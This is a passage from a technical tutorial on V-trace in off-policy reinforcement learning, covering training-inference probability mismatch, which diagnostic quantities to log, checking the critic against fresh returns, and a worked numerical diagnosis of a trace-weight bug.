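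In another experiment, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the trainer used p in place of μ. The reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while the estimated KL divergence between the current and old policies stayed almost flat. The trainer computed both policies' probabilities for that estimate, so it could not show a disagreement with the generator. The average gap in log-probability between the trainer and the generator was small, but for some tokens it was close to 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Logging only the average would therefore miss the worst tokens.

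Using the generator's own probabilities only partly solved the problem. The reward still fell to about 0.4, probably because an update that makes a token more likely in the training program may not do so in the generator. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) similarly points out that the best parameters for the training program need not be the best for the generator. Truncating the p/μ ratios and rejecting responses with a large total mismatch came close to VeXact's results. The VeXact experiments used methods without a critic, so they show the harm to the policy update, not to V-trace's targets.

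A short test covers much of this. The largest and smallest ratios should both be close to 1 when the actor and the learner are loaded with the same weights, and the ratios should move away from 1 when the weights differ.

### What to log during training

Five quantities describe how far V-trace is from evaluating π. The table gives their values in the running example with both caps at 1.

| Quantity | Value | What it shows | What it can miss |
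|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratios above ρ̄ | 20% | How often the cap acts | Important actions that μ rarely takes |
| Mean TD-error weight | 0.4 | How much the two policies overlap | Whether the difference affects the value |
| KL(π ‖ π_ρ̄) | 0.193 | How far the evaluated policy is from π | Whether the difference affects the value |
| Effective trace length | 1.56 | How close the targets are to one-step learning | Fixed-point bias |
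| Data age | depends on the system | Delays and stalled actors | How much each update changed the policy |

The share of truncated ratios can be very misleading. In the earlier case where μ takes R 1 percent of the time and π takes it 99 percent of the time, the cap affects only 1 percent of the data, but the bias is large. The mean TD-error weight of 0.02 is a much clearer warning.

A high mean weight can hide low weights in the states that matter. If the weight is 0.1 in one state out of a hundred and 1 in the rest, the mean is 0.991, but the critic may be badly wrong in that state. Logging the mean separately for groups of states, such as stages of a task, helps find such cases. A low mean weight doesn't prove bias either, because a deterministic target policy can produce one without bias.

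The KL divergence is the quantity that Schmitt and colleagues use for their trust region. For one state it equals

KL(π ‖ π_ρ̄) = log Z + E_π[max(0, log(w/ρ̄))],

where w is the full ratio and Z is the mean TD-error weight in that state. In the running example this is log 0.4 + 0.8 × log 4 = 0.193. If the data contain only the recorded action's probability, the learner can estimate the second term by weighting each sample by w. It can't calculate Z for each state, but using the batch average in its place gives an overestimate of the average divergence, which is the safer direction.

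The effective trace length is the average of 1 + γc_0 + γ²c_0c_1 + … over the data. In the running example, it would be 10 if the data were on-policy and trajectories never ended. A sudden drop means the learner is bootstrapping more, so errors in the critic matter more and learning may slow down.

RLlib logs the policy lag, which measures data age. According to sven1977 in *Add off-policy'ness metric to new API stack*, this lag should be as close to one update as possible for IMPALA. It is best to log the age of the oldest data in each batch as well as the average, because one stalled actor barely changes the average. Outdated rewards and numerical mismatch can occur even at an age of zero, so logging age doesn't detect them.

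Many libraries also log the effective sample size, which Swift's *training inference mismatch* page defines as 1/E[(w/E[w])²]. It equals 1 when all samples have equal weight. In the running example, truncating the ratios at 1 raises it from 0.31 to 0.64 but also introduces a fixed-point bias of −3, so a higher effective sample size does not mean a more accurate critic.

Li's example code warns when the average weight falls outside 0.5 to 2 or the effective sample size falls below 0.3. These thresholds are a reasonable starting point for language models, but they don't measure errors in value. Recording the full and truncated ratios separately is better, because the average full ratio tests the probabilities and the average truncated ratio measures how much the cap removes.

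### Comparing the critic with fresh returns

All these logs except data age depend on the recorded probabilities, and none uses the returns that π actually earns. The decisive check is to freeze the policy and the critic, let π pick every action from some chosen starting states, and compare the average discounted return with the critic's prediction.

This shows whether the critic is wrong about π, but not why. To find out, repeat the runs with the intermediate policy π_ρ̄ from the same states. The critic's total error then splits into two parts:

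V − V^π = (V − V^{π_ρ̄}) + (V^{π_ρ̄} − V^π).

The difference V − V^{π_ρ̄} is ordinary critic error, which can come from unfinished learning, a network that can't represent the values, or a bug. The difference V^{π_ρ̄} − V^π is the fixed-point bias, and only changing the cap, the data or the method will remove it.

Running π_ρ̄ requires μ's probabilities in states that may not be in the data, so the system must keep a copy of μ. The system can then choose actions by the rejection method described earlier. If the training data come from many old policies, multi-step V-trace has no single π_ρ̄ of this form. A cleaner test is to train a copy of the critic on data from one saved policy and check that copy.

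The returns must come from real rewards up to a distant cut-off, because using the critic to fill in the rest would bring back the error that the test is meant to measure. With a discount of 0.9, stopping after 66 steps leaves out at most 0.1 percent of the largest possible return. With a discount of 0.99, the same accuracy takes 688 steps.

A critic can be accurate in the states that μ visited and wrong in those that π visits, so both are worth testing. Errors of opposite sign can cancel in an average over all states, so the comparison should also cover individual states or groups of states. If the simulator can't restart from a saved state, the test can use every state along a fresh run, but returns from the same run overlap and aren't independent samples.

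### A diagnosis with numbers

Suppose a learner runs the example with both caps at 1, and its critic settles at 6.40. In 400 fresh runs, π's return averages 8.0, with a standard error of 0.05, so the critic's estimate is 1.6 too low for π.

Judging by the logs, truncation appears to be the cause. The cap truncates 20 percent of the ratios, the mean TD-error weight is 0.4, and the KL divergence is 0.193. The obvious response is to raise ρ̄.

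But 400 runs of π_ρ̄ average 5.0, with a standard error of 0.06. The total error of −1.6 is the sum of a fixed-point bias of −3.0 and a critic error of +1.4. Truncation can't explain why the critic overestimates the value of π_ρ̄, the policy it should be evaluating. Raising ρ̄ to 4 would remove the bias but leave the critic at 8.77, which is too high for π as well.

Restarting the critic from 0 and from 10 gives 6.40 both times, so unfinished learning doesn't explain the +1.4. The critic's capacity doesn't explain it either, because a table with one entry can represent any value. Setting c̄ = 0 gives one-step targets, which use no traces, and the critic then converges to 5.0, so the fault must be in the traces.

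Finally, compare the program's targets with a slow loop for the actions R, L, R, with every estimate at 4:

| | First target | Second target | Third target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 4.699 | 4.44 | 4.6 |
| Slow loop | 4.6315 | 4.035 | 4.6 |

The third targets agree because no later step affects them. The program's second target is 4 − 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 × 0.6, which uses the trace weight of the following R (1) when it should use that of the L (0.25). Using the following action's weight would be correct for Retrace.

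After the correction, the critic settles at 5.0, which agrees with the runs of π_ρ̄. Its gap from π's value has grown from 1.6 to 3.0, but the whole gap is now truncation bias. Raising ρ̄ to 4 brings the critic to 8.0, which is π's value.
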